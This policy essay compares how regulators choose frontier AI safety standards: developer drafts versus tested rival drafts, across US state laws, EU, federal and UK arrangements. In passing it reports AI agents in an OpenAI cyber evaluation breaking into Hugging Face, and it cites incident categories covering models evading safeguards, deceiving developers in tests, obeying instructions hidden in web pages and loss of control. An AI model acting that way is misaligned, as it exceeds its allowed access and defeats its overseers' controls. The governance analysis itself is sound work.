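# Rival drafts or the developer's draft: how a regulator should choose safety standards for frontier AI

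## What a safety standard is and who drafts them for frontier AI now

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and governments have begun to set safety standards for these companies. A safety standard is a written requirement that a developer must meet, or that others expect it to meet, with a way to check compliance. A regulator can start from the developer's own draft, or it can ask independent authors for several complete drafts and test them against each other. The developer knows its systems better than any official does, but it also bears the cost of a strict rule and so has the most to gain from a weak one.

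Proposed standards can differ, for example, on how soon a developer must tell the government about a serious incident. A company might propose notifying the authority within 15 days of confirming a qualifying incident, while an outside safety group might propose 24 hours from the first suspicion that a system has acted outside its limits, whether or not anyone was harmed.

These two clauses are made up. The number of days is probably a smaller difference between them than what starts the count. The company's clause counts from confirmation, so a slow internal inquiry pushes the deadline back without breaching it, and presumably the company decides what "qualifying" means. The outside group's clause requires the developer to report early suspicions, which are often wrong, and an authority that receives hundreds of them may miss the one that mattered. To choose sensibly, a regulator needs to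 know how long it takes to reconstruct from logs what an AI system did and how many alarms turn out to be false, and the developer has most of that information.

Real texts differ in the same ways. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notification about a "qualifying" event. It is a set of slides for a government workshop in May 2026, apparently by an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours where there is imminent danger, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. US federal guidance of October 2026 covers near-misses too, but sets no deadline for telling the public beyond "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

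### Frameworks, drafts and reviews

Legislators mostly define frontier AI by the amount of computation used to train a model. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations and reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU sets it at 10^25, a tenth of that. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine state, international and company texts, used estimates from May 2026 to count three models above the states' threshold and about fifteen more between the two. Those estimates come from outsiders and the count has probably changed since, but it shows roughly how much a draft's choice of threshold can change the number of models covered.

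A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. A framework might state that a model able to help someone build a biological weapon may not go on sale until certain protections are in place. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to that month's update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish one, and four more joined them later.

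A developer's draft is a draft standard written by a company, or a group of companies, that the standard will bind. A framework works as a developer's draft when it becomes the basis of a legal duty. In single-draft review, a regulator starts from one draft and accepts, amends or rejects it. In competing-proposal review, the regulator obtains two or more complete drafts of the same standard from separate authors, tests them on the same criteria and gives reasons for its choice.

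A rival draft has to be complete. A letter that asks a regulator to shorten the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to three is a comment, because it leaves the definition of an incident, the event that starts the deadline and everything else as the original drafter had them. An independent author is a drafter that the companies neither own nor pay and that does not depend on them for future business, which excludes even a consultancy that hopes to audit OpenAI next year.

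In single-draft review, the regulator has no other complete draft to compare with the one it is reviewing, whether a company, an official or a professor wrote it.

### Writing, approving and checking

Debates about outside involvement in AI safety often fail to distinguish between writing a standard, approving it, and checking whether a developer meets it. A verifier is an organisation that does the checking, whoever wrote the standard. Proposals to license private verifiers therefore don't settle who writes the standard that the verifiers would apply.

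Much of the fighting in legislatures has been about who checks developers' work. CSIS reports that New York's original bill required developers to use outside evaluators, but the requirement was dropped after fierce opposition, and that the same requirement was added to California's bill in July 2025 and removed before the final vote. Both laws now ask developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. In the same dispute in Europe, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Outside evaluation would address that complaint, but a company that writes its own standard could still make it easy to meet.

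Checking covers two activities. A model evaluation tests what a system can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. Auditors usually take the standard as given, but an evaluation can produce evidence that the standard is too weak.

### The three American state laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to have a safety framework but leaves the contents to each company. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers must explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. On that description, the main risk to a developer with a thin framework is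 bad publicity. Outside standards come in through the text the developer writes. According to the bill digest at CalMatters, a large developer must describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

Incident reporting is an exception, because legislators wrote that rule themselves. They set the deadline and listed the kinds of incident, one of which is a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The statute (text at CounselStack) requires each report to give the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. The developer still judges first whether an incident qualifies, although members of the public can also file reports.

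New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the amendments replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of the original provisions. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

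Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike California's law, it gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the authority to make rules, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the office can also approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting. New York therefore has a public body that could one day write or commission something more detailed than the statute.

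Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. Dougherty (2026), who covered the signing of SB 315 on 6 July 2026, reported that it drew on the California and New York bills, and that lawmakers put the three states' share of the US AI market at roughly 40%. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Illinois law adds a new requirement: developers must retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Because the developer writes the framework, the auditor will largely be checking the company against its own document. The framework and audit duties do not start until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which also describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins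 puts the maximum penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue that brings a company under the audit duty.

The three laws look alike partly because the same people and companies took part in all of them. CSIS calls this coevolution and finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that match industry practice passed. Developers also offered text directly to legislators. Anthropic published a transparency framework as a recommendation for lawmakers. Of the nine texts CSIS compared, it was the only one without security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. One gap in one proposal is little evidence that developers' drafts are generally weak. CSIS attributes the lighter requirements in industry texts to a preference for flexibility, which need not mean that developers want to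 do less. Still, a legislator who had only Anthropic's proposal might not have noticed that security measures were missing.

### Brussels, Washington and London

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act words these duties broadly, and the detail is in a code of practice. Independent chairs drafted the code, and Bengio chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation. This is the clearest case so far of someone other than a developer or a government agency writing a frontier AI standard, but signing the code is voluntary.

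In the US government, a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency, drafts the standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an executive order that has agencies write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". The centre has no power to license anyone, and NIST describes it as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and research.

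On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. This is CAISSI's most detailed text on incidents. The agencies drafted it, and members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov. The consortium brought together more than 280 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

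The new document shows how much a drafter settles through definitions. It covers cases in which an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that if an agent obeys instructions an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed, so on its own it falls outside the definition. This may well be the right definition, but a rival drafter could have written a different one, and the agencies would then have had to defend their choice against a worked-out alternative.

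The practices may not stay voluntary for long either. Frances Green, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review piece and a member of a consortium task force herself, expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct in contracts, insurance and litigation. If New York's new office accepted federal guidance as an alternative for incident reporting, text from CAISSI could also gain legal force without a legislature voting on it. It is hard to say whether the October document would be definite enough to qualify.

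NIST works with its consortium on what it calls zero drafts, preliminary texts that are as thorough as the participants can make them and then go into private standard-setting, according to NIST's announcement of the consortium's new scope. This process lets outsiders help with the writing early, but the participants work on a common text. The White House and leading developers have also agreed to a joint commitment under which each company runs its own internal controls and picks its own external auditor, according to Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan an industry standards body, which would move more of the first drafting to developers acting together.

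The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced on 12 October 2026 that it would work with industry and others to develop technical best practice for frontier developers. The institute tests models and has its own technical staff, so it could draft a standard competently. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* notes that the institute does not approve or ban models. It depends on voluntary agreements for access to models. That access seemed at risk in September, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

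Binding rules in Britain would have to come from ministers and Parliament. On the day of AISI's announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that many details remained open, including which organisations the reporting duty would apply to.

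### Whether anyone compares complete drafts

The table is current as of early November 2026. For the state laws, it covers the safety framework because that contains most of their substance.

| Arrangement | First drafter | Other complete drafts considered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Each developer | None required | The developer, within duties the legislature set |
| New York, RAISE Act | Each developer | None required for frameworks; two texts competed for the statute | The developer, within the statute and any rules the new office makes |
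| Illinois, SB 315 | Each developer | None required | The developer; an outside auditor checks compliance |
| EU code of practice | Independent chairs | None known | Each company, by signing or not; the AI Act sets the underlying duties |
| US incident practices | CAISSI with two security agencies | None known | The agencies on the text; each developer on whether to follow it |
| White House joint commitment | Each developer, for its own controls | None required | The developer; an auditor of its choice checks |
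| UK best practice | AISI with industry and others, still to come | None announced | Not settled |

No regime in the table collects complete rival drafts and tests them against common criteria, and no other AI regulator appears to have done so by that date. An agency may have weighed alternatives in private, which the published texts would not show.

New York came closest to choosing between rival drafts, more or less by accident. Its lawmakers had two full texts, the bill they had passed and the California law, and the final act combines parts of both. But they negotiated the final text under the governor's conditions and pressure from industry. Nobody seems to have tested the two texts against the same past incidents or published reasons for preferring one clause to the other. The new office in the Department of Financial Services could do both when it makes rules. If it follows the usual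 American procedure, notice and comment, it will instead publish one proposed rule, receive public comments and answer them in the final version.

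## The case for starting from the developer's draft

New York's new office will need a draft to publish for comment, and the companies it regulates could probably supply one sooner than anyone else. They also know things outsiders would have to ask about, such as which of their tests give stable results and how long a safeguard takes to build. Without that knowledge, a regulator may demand a test that nobody can run.

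Supporters of the developer's draft also argue that it would be faster. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in July 2026 and wanted it working "before year-end" (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Governments that write their own standards tend to take longer. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would require models to meet standards set by the government, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

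Some also argue that firms follow rules they helped to write, because they have already built the procedures and can't easily call them unworkable. That is plausible, but AI companies have not always followed even the commitments they wrote themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Six companies that had promised a framework at the Seoul summit had not published one. These promises were voluntary, and the companies might have behaved differently under a legal duty.

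The last reassurance is that the regulator still decides. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules". On this view, officials can amend or reject a developer's draft. Studies of business influence on rulemaking have looked at how often officials in other fields do so. For frontier AI, the more immediate problem is that some leading proposals don't clearly give anyone the power to reject a draft.

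### A company's own framework above a legal minimum

In the lightest version of the approach, each company writes its own safety framework and the law sets a minimum for what goes in it. The minimum can be very low, as in California, or fairly demanding, as in the EU, where companies that sign the code of practice have to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would require frontier companies to maintain and publish frameworks, with a new regulator to enforce the duty. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet said which companies the law would cover or when it would start.

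A low minimum gives developers an incentive to promise less. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that writes "we may consider pausing" can hardly violate that commitment.

OpenAI proposed a national version of this arrangement on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) notes that the proposal came out a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A company that has already finished a draft can offer it when legislators start looking for one.

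Under the blueprint, Congress would build on what the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common and override state laws on the same risks. Each developer would publish its own framework, and large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow theirs. CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, would develop safety standards, certify outside assessors and evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The blueprint does not mention whether CAISI could reject a framework it considers too weak.

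OpenAI makes a fair argument that a new institution needs staff and expertise before it takes on heavy duties. It also argues that testing models well requires several sources of expertise rather than a single gatekeeper, which seems to apply just as well to writing the standards.

Under one clause in the blueprint, companies would report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". About six weeks after OpenAI published it, agents the company was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, as METR reported that August. Read literally, the clause would have covered the break-in only if the agents ran on models that OpenAI had already deployed. I don't read the wording as bad faith, since the blueprint also calls for outside assessors to examine powerful systems that companies use internally.

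A regulator could have closed the gap with a small amendment, and the federal incident practices of October 2026 cover training and testing. But the agencies published those practices after the break-in. An official reading the blueprint in June would have had to notice without help that the word "deployed" mattered.

Congress may still give a federal regulator more power than OpenAI proposed. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills from late 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly have the government set the safety standards itself, and another, the FRONTIER Act, would create no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law by early December.

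### What the companies' frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from an earlier paper, which adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher marked each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion in three of the four areas, a second marked the fourth area, and two more reviewed all the marks. A mark of 25% means the framework addresses the point with few details, and 50% means important gaps remain. Firm commitments received higher marks than phrases like "may consider".

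Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median | Best single company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
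| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The researchers scored only the text of the frameworks, not how safe each company is. A company with good habits but a thin document does badly, and one that sets a danger threshold far too high can still earn marks for having a threshold. They call their benchmark aspirational. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Other raters, who look at more than the frameworks, rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead.

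I think the gap between 34% and 54% matters more than the ranking. A regulator that started from the best single framework would miss many provisions that are hard to dismiss as impractical, because another developer has already accepted them. It could avoid this by drawing on all twelve frameworks, and it would still be starting from developers' drafts. But some areas are weak in every framework. On preventing loss of control over an AI system, for example, the companies mostly describe open research directions rather than safeguards, so combining their texts wouldn't help much.

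### Guidance that industry writes and a regulator endorses

Nuclear power is a better example in favor of the approach. The older rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water. Companies planning reactors cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal needed another way to show which accidents their designs could withstand. A project led by the utility Southern Company and supported by the Department of Energy developed one. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published it in 2019 as NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed it with clarifications in June 2020 in Regulatory Guide 1.233.

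An applicant that uses the method lists the sequences of events that could release radiation. For each, it estimates how often the sequence would happen and what dose a person at the edge of the site would receive. It compares these estimates with a target line, which requires more likely accidents to have smaller doses. The applicant uses the results to decide which equipment needs the strictest treatment, then checks whether the design relies too heavily on any one safeguard.

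The industry wrote this method, but it based the target line largely on dose limits and safety goals that the NRC had already set, so the companies did not choose how much risk the public should bear. Companies can also propose a different method to the NRC, which can refuse a licence to anyone who fails to make the case.

An AI regulator that tried the same thing today would have no such numbers to check a draft against. The frameworks wouldn't supply them either, since all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A regulator that endorsed a developer's guidance would probably endorse the developer's view of acceptable risk along with the method. It could avoid this by setting the acceptable level of risk first and inviting industry to write the rest, which seems to me the most useful lesson from NEI 18-04.

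The example gives less support to the argument from speed. The industry had a working draft in 2018, so about two years passed before the endorsement, even with an experienced regulator and a cooperative industry.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for US brokers and licenses the people who work for them. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains, and it answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For most substantive rules, FINRA has to file its text with the SEC, which takes public comments and then approves or rejects it. This is single-draft review with an industry body as the author. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so they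 can't escape a rule by resigning.

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his proposal for a US-led AI version on 14 July 2026. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Developers would at first share new models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, as Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported. Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry, because the body would have to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing.

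Other technology executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Block's Jack Dorsey, quickly supported the idea, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a tougher model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes it as a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block releases from its first day.

For a while it seemed Hassabis might get the government oversight he had proposed. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report from three days after his essay that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were setting up a safety group without government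 oversight and hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the group's tentative name and notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

The fullest public account of the plan, 李's Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relies on The Information's unnamed sources. The authority would support outside testing before release, set criteria for which models need evaluation, write rules for incident reports, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its founders had not settled who could join or whether it would test models itself. They had discussed Beth Barnes, who runs METR, as a possible scientific adviser, but had not yet contacted everyone on their list. An expert who took a paid post there would no longer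 be an independent author.

OpenAI has publicly confirmed part of this, saying on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Some aggregator sites claimed the body launched in October, but neither the companies nor a major news organisation appears to have confirmed this, so as of early December it is safest to treat the authority as a plan.

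The comparison with FINRA is weak without the SEC's role. An industry body that nobody has to join, and whose rules no agency approves, is closer to a trade association. A regulator could still adopt its standards later, and by then companies would have built their procedures around them.

Smaller companies worry about a different problem. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" and said that the real dispute was over who writes the rules. Cohere's framework got the lowest score of the twelve, so the company may have reasons to dislike strict ones. But Gomez could still be right, because three companies that decide which models need evaluation could set the threshold to suit themselves. A regulator that saw only their draft would find this hard to detect.

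### Drafters who loosen their own text

Critics say that a company will relax its own standard once the standard becomes a burden. Anthropic had pledged in its safety framework to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in the framework's third version, in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues' comparison used the earlier version, so Anthropic's 34% does not reflect the change.

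xAI's case looks worse to me. It put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework and took them out of the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which it had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capability.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a lone pause achieves little if competitors carry on, and may let a less careful company take the lead. They can add that a company that could never revise its framework would commit to very little in it. Amodei's later position fits the first reply. In September 2026 he called on the whole industry to slow down and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

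The change was also public, and California's SB 53 now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But explaining a change is much easier than getting permission for it. If the Nuclear Energy Institute softened NEI 18-04, the new text would have no standing with the NRC until the NRC endorsed it. The objection is therefore strong against frameworks that companies can revise alone, and much weaker against a draft whose revisions a regulator has to approve. A joint industry body would stop one company from backing out quietly, though its members could still agree to weaken the standard together.

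### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can only amend what it understands. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. During development Boeing made its MCAS software considerably more powerful, and FAA officials who helped approve the aircraft did not fully understand the change. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the 2020 investigation report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the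 employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

Boeing's employees judged whether a design met airworthiness rules that the FAA had written, so they were verifying compliance rather than drafting standards. A supporter of developers' drafts can fairly say that the case is mainly a warning against letting a company check its own work.

I don't think that settles the matter, because Boeing also wrote documents that determined how the rules would apply. It proposed how it would show compliance and assessed how serious an MCAS failure would be, which affected how much protection against failure the design needed. Rating a hazard too low has much the same effect as defining an incident too narrowly in a standard. Outsiders might spot a narrow definition in a published draft, whereas Boeing's assessments were confidential. But if a developer leaves out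 a hazard that only its staff know about, public comment is unlikely to reveal it. Economists have formal models of how much an adviser with a stake in the outcome will disclose.

After the crashes, Congress kept the system of delegation but tightened it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 strengthened the FAA's oversight of the company employees who act on the agency's behalf and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. Supporters of the developer's draft could ask for the same arrangement in AI, where the company writes the text and the law punishes it for hiding what it knows. OpenAI's blueprint already includes whistleblower protections and a mandatory government evaluation before release, which would give officials some information that doesn't come through the drafter.

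However, a duty to disclose works only for hazards the company has found. None of the twelve frameworks scored above 10% for committing to look for new kinds of risk.

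## The case for testing rival drafts from independent authors

One reason for a second draft is that the first determines which questions people argue about and which words they use, such as "deployed" in OpenAI's blueprint. A company's draft will also leave out any hazard the company has not looked for, and an official who works from that draft has little reason to look for it either.

Public comment is unlikely to fix this, since commenters start from the agency's text. Writing a complete alternative takes months, usually nobody pays for the work, and the agency can treat the result as one more comment. This argument is based on incentives, so it could be wrong about what people do in actual rulemakings.

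Anyone who writes a second complete draft has to answer the questions that the first author settled without saying so. An official can then compare the two drafts to find where they differ, without first suspecting a problem. The official can also test both answers to a question on the same cases.

Congress has accidentally produced an example of rival drafts. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of the House introduced two bills with rules for reporting AI incidents. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes. The other is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

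| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if it threatens life or serious injury |
| Systems covered | Those offered to third parties | Also those a developer uses internally |
| Incidents during tests | Excluded if they occur within structured testing | No general exclusion, but deceiving the developer in a test designed to provoke deception does not count |

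The Hugging Face break-in began in a test involving an unreleased OpenAI model, so the Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered it, even though the break-in prompted the bill. The break-in would probably count as "loss of control" under the FRONTIER Act, although that bill's definitions don't explain the phrase.

The comparison took only a few minutes of reading. It doesn't show which deadline is better, since a report filed after 72 hours may be half wrong. It also wouldn't reveal a hazard that both sets of sponsors had overlooked.

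### How a contest would run

If New York's new office wanted to hold a contest between complete drafts of an incident-reporting standard, it would first issue a call for drafts. The call would state what the standard has to achieve, what the law allows and how the office will judge the entries. It would have to leave words like "incident" for entrants to define, or the office would be setting the vocabulary itself. The office should publish its criteria before it sees any draft, so that it can't fit them to a favourite.

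Developers should be able to submit drafts, alone or together, because they know things other entrants don't. But at least one draft has to come from an independent author, or the office might receive three versions of the same industry text. A would-be auditor could also submit a draft, but wouldn't count as the independent author. Every entrant would have to disclose its funders and submit a complete draft.

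A university group can't match a developer's legal department without money. The office could pay part of the cost, as a US product-safety law of 1972 allowed, or charge developers a levy and distribute it to independent authors. The levy would keep those authors independent only if developers had no say in who received it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a similar arrangement for inspection fees, in which developers pay into a fund that the regulator runs and the fund pays the inspectors.

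All entrants would then work from the same evidence, such as past incident reports, redacted logs and false-alarm figures. If only the developer had the logs, its draft would look better informed, and the office would mostly be rewarding the developer's access to them.

The office would next test each draft on the same set of cases, some real, some invented and some harmless. Readers who had not written any of the drafts would decide separately what each draft called for in each case. The office could count the serious incidents a draft missed, the false alarms it produced, the hours of work it required and the times two readers disagreed about what it meant. NIST has used public contests to choose encryption algorithms, but a legal text is harder to test than an algorithm.

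The office would publish its results and explain each important choice, including why it rejected the alternatives. If the standard failed, a court or a later official could then find the mistake. ARI complains that the Trump administration now holds back frontier models on "unspecified criteria", which leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

The final text could combine drafts, but it would then need its own round of tests, because a clause that works in one draft can fail when combined with clauses from another. For example, a 24-hour reporting deadline might suit a draft that defines incidents narrowly, but with a broad definition it might produce more reports than the office could handle. After testing, the office could submit the combined text for ordinary notice and comment and attach the rejected drafts for commenters to see.

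### Merging drafts or picking one whole

Letting the office merge drafts affects what people submit. Suppose two drafts differ only in how many days a company has to report. The company wants a long deadline and the safety group a short one. If both expect the office to split the difference, each does better by exaggerating. Offers of 10 days and 4 days lead to a 7-day deadline, but if the company asks for 30 days instead, the deadline becomes 17 days.

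Final-offer selection removes that option, because the decider must pick one side's offer and can't change it. An extreme offer is therefore risky, since the decider may pick the other side's instead. Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes this way since the 1970s.

A simple model shows how strong the effect is. The office has its own view of the right deadline, *x*, and picks whichever offer is closer. The drafters don't know *x* exactly. Call the short offer *s*, the long offer *l* and the midpoint between them *m*. The office picks *s* if *x* is below *m*, which happens with probability *F(m)*, so the expected deadline is

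*s* × *F(m)* + *l* × (1 − *F(m)*).

If the company raises its offer by a day, it gains a day in the cases it wins, which have probability 1 − *F(m)*. But the midpoint also moves up by half a day, so the company loses some cases it would have won, and each of those costs it *l* − *s* days. Write *f(m)* for the probability density of *x* at the midpoint. The company stops raising its offer when the gain equals the loss:

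1 − *F(m)* = (*l* − *s*) × *f(m)* / 2.

The safety group faces the same trade-off in reverse, and stops lowering its offer when *F(m)* equals the same quantity. Both conditions hold only if *F(m)* is one half, which gives

*l* − *s* = 1 / *f(m)*.

If the drafters' uncertainty about *x* follows a normal distribution, the gap between their offers is about 2.5 times its standard deviation. For example, if both sides expect the office to favour about 8 days, with a standard deviation of 2, they will offer 5.5 and 10.5 days. If the standard deviation is 4, they will offer 3 and 13, and the office will have to accept one of them.

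So the rule limits exaggeration only as far as the drafters can predict the regulator's judgment, which is one more reason to publish the criteria first. The model also depends on the office already having a view of the right deadline. A new AI regulator may not have one and would be running the contest partly to form it.

Real standards have dozens of clauses, which makes a whole-draft rule harder to use. One unreasonable clause can make an otherwise good draft lose, which encourages drafters to be restrained. But the office may have to accept a bad clause along with the good ones, or adopt a text that omits something important. Anthropic's proposal to legislators had no security measures, and under strict final-offer selection nobody could have added them.

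Merging the drafts seems the better choice for safety standards, provided the office uses test results to choose between clauses. Authors can gain by exaggerating when officials compromise between drafts, but they gain much less when officials have to show why one clause did better than another. The office could also choose one draft as the base and publish its reasons for any change. Authors would then still have something to lose by overreaching, though less than under a strict rule against merging.

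### How far the nearest AI proposals go

None of the main participants in the American debate seems to have proposed a full contest between rival drafts, though ARI comes close on who should write the standards. The first condition in ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* is "Safety standards not set by developers alone." ARI accepts that the companies have the deepest expertise and wants that expertise to inform the rules, but it distinguishes giving input from writing them.

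Under its blueprint, developers first file their own frameworks. The regulator then sets minimum standards every framework must meet, and revises them on a regular cycle. It draws on the companies' published commitments, government technical analysis, independent research and inspection findings. If one company shows that a stronger safeguard is practical, the regulator can require it of every company in the next cycle. New standards may use different methods, but they can't lower the margin of safety.

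This would address much of the weakness in the twelve existing frameworks, whose best provisions combined scored far above any single framework. It would also stop companies from quietly relaxing their promises. But the regulator would still write a single draft from many sources, and the blueprint doesn't require it to obtain a complete alternative or test one against its own. A regulator that misunderstood the problem could collect plenty of input and still overlook the error.

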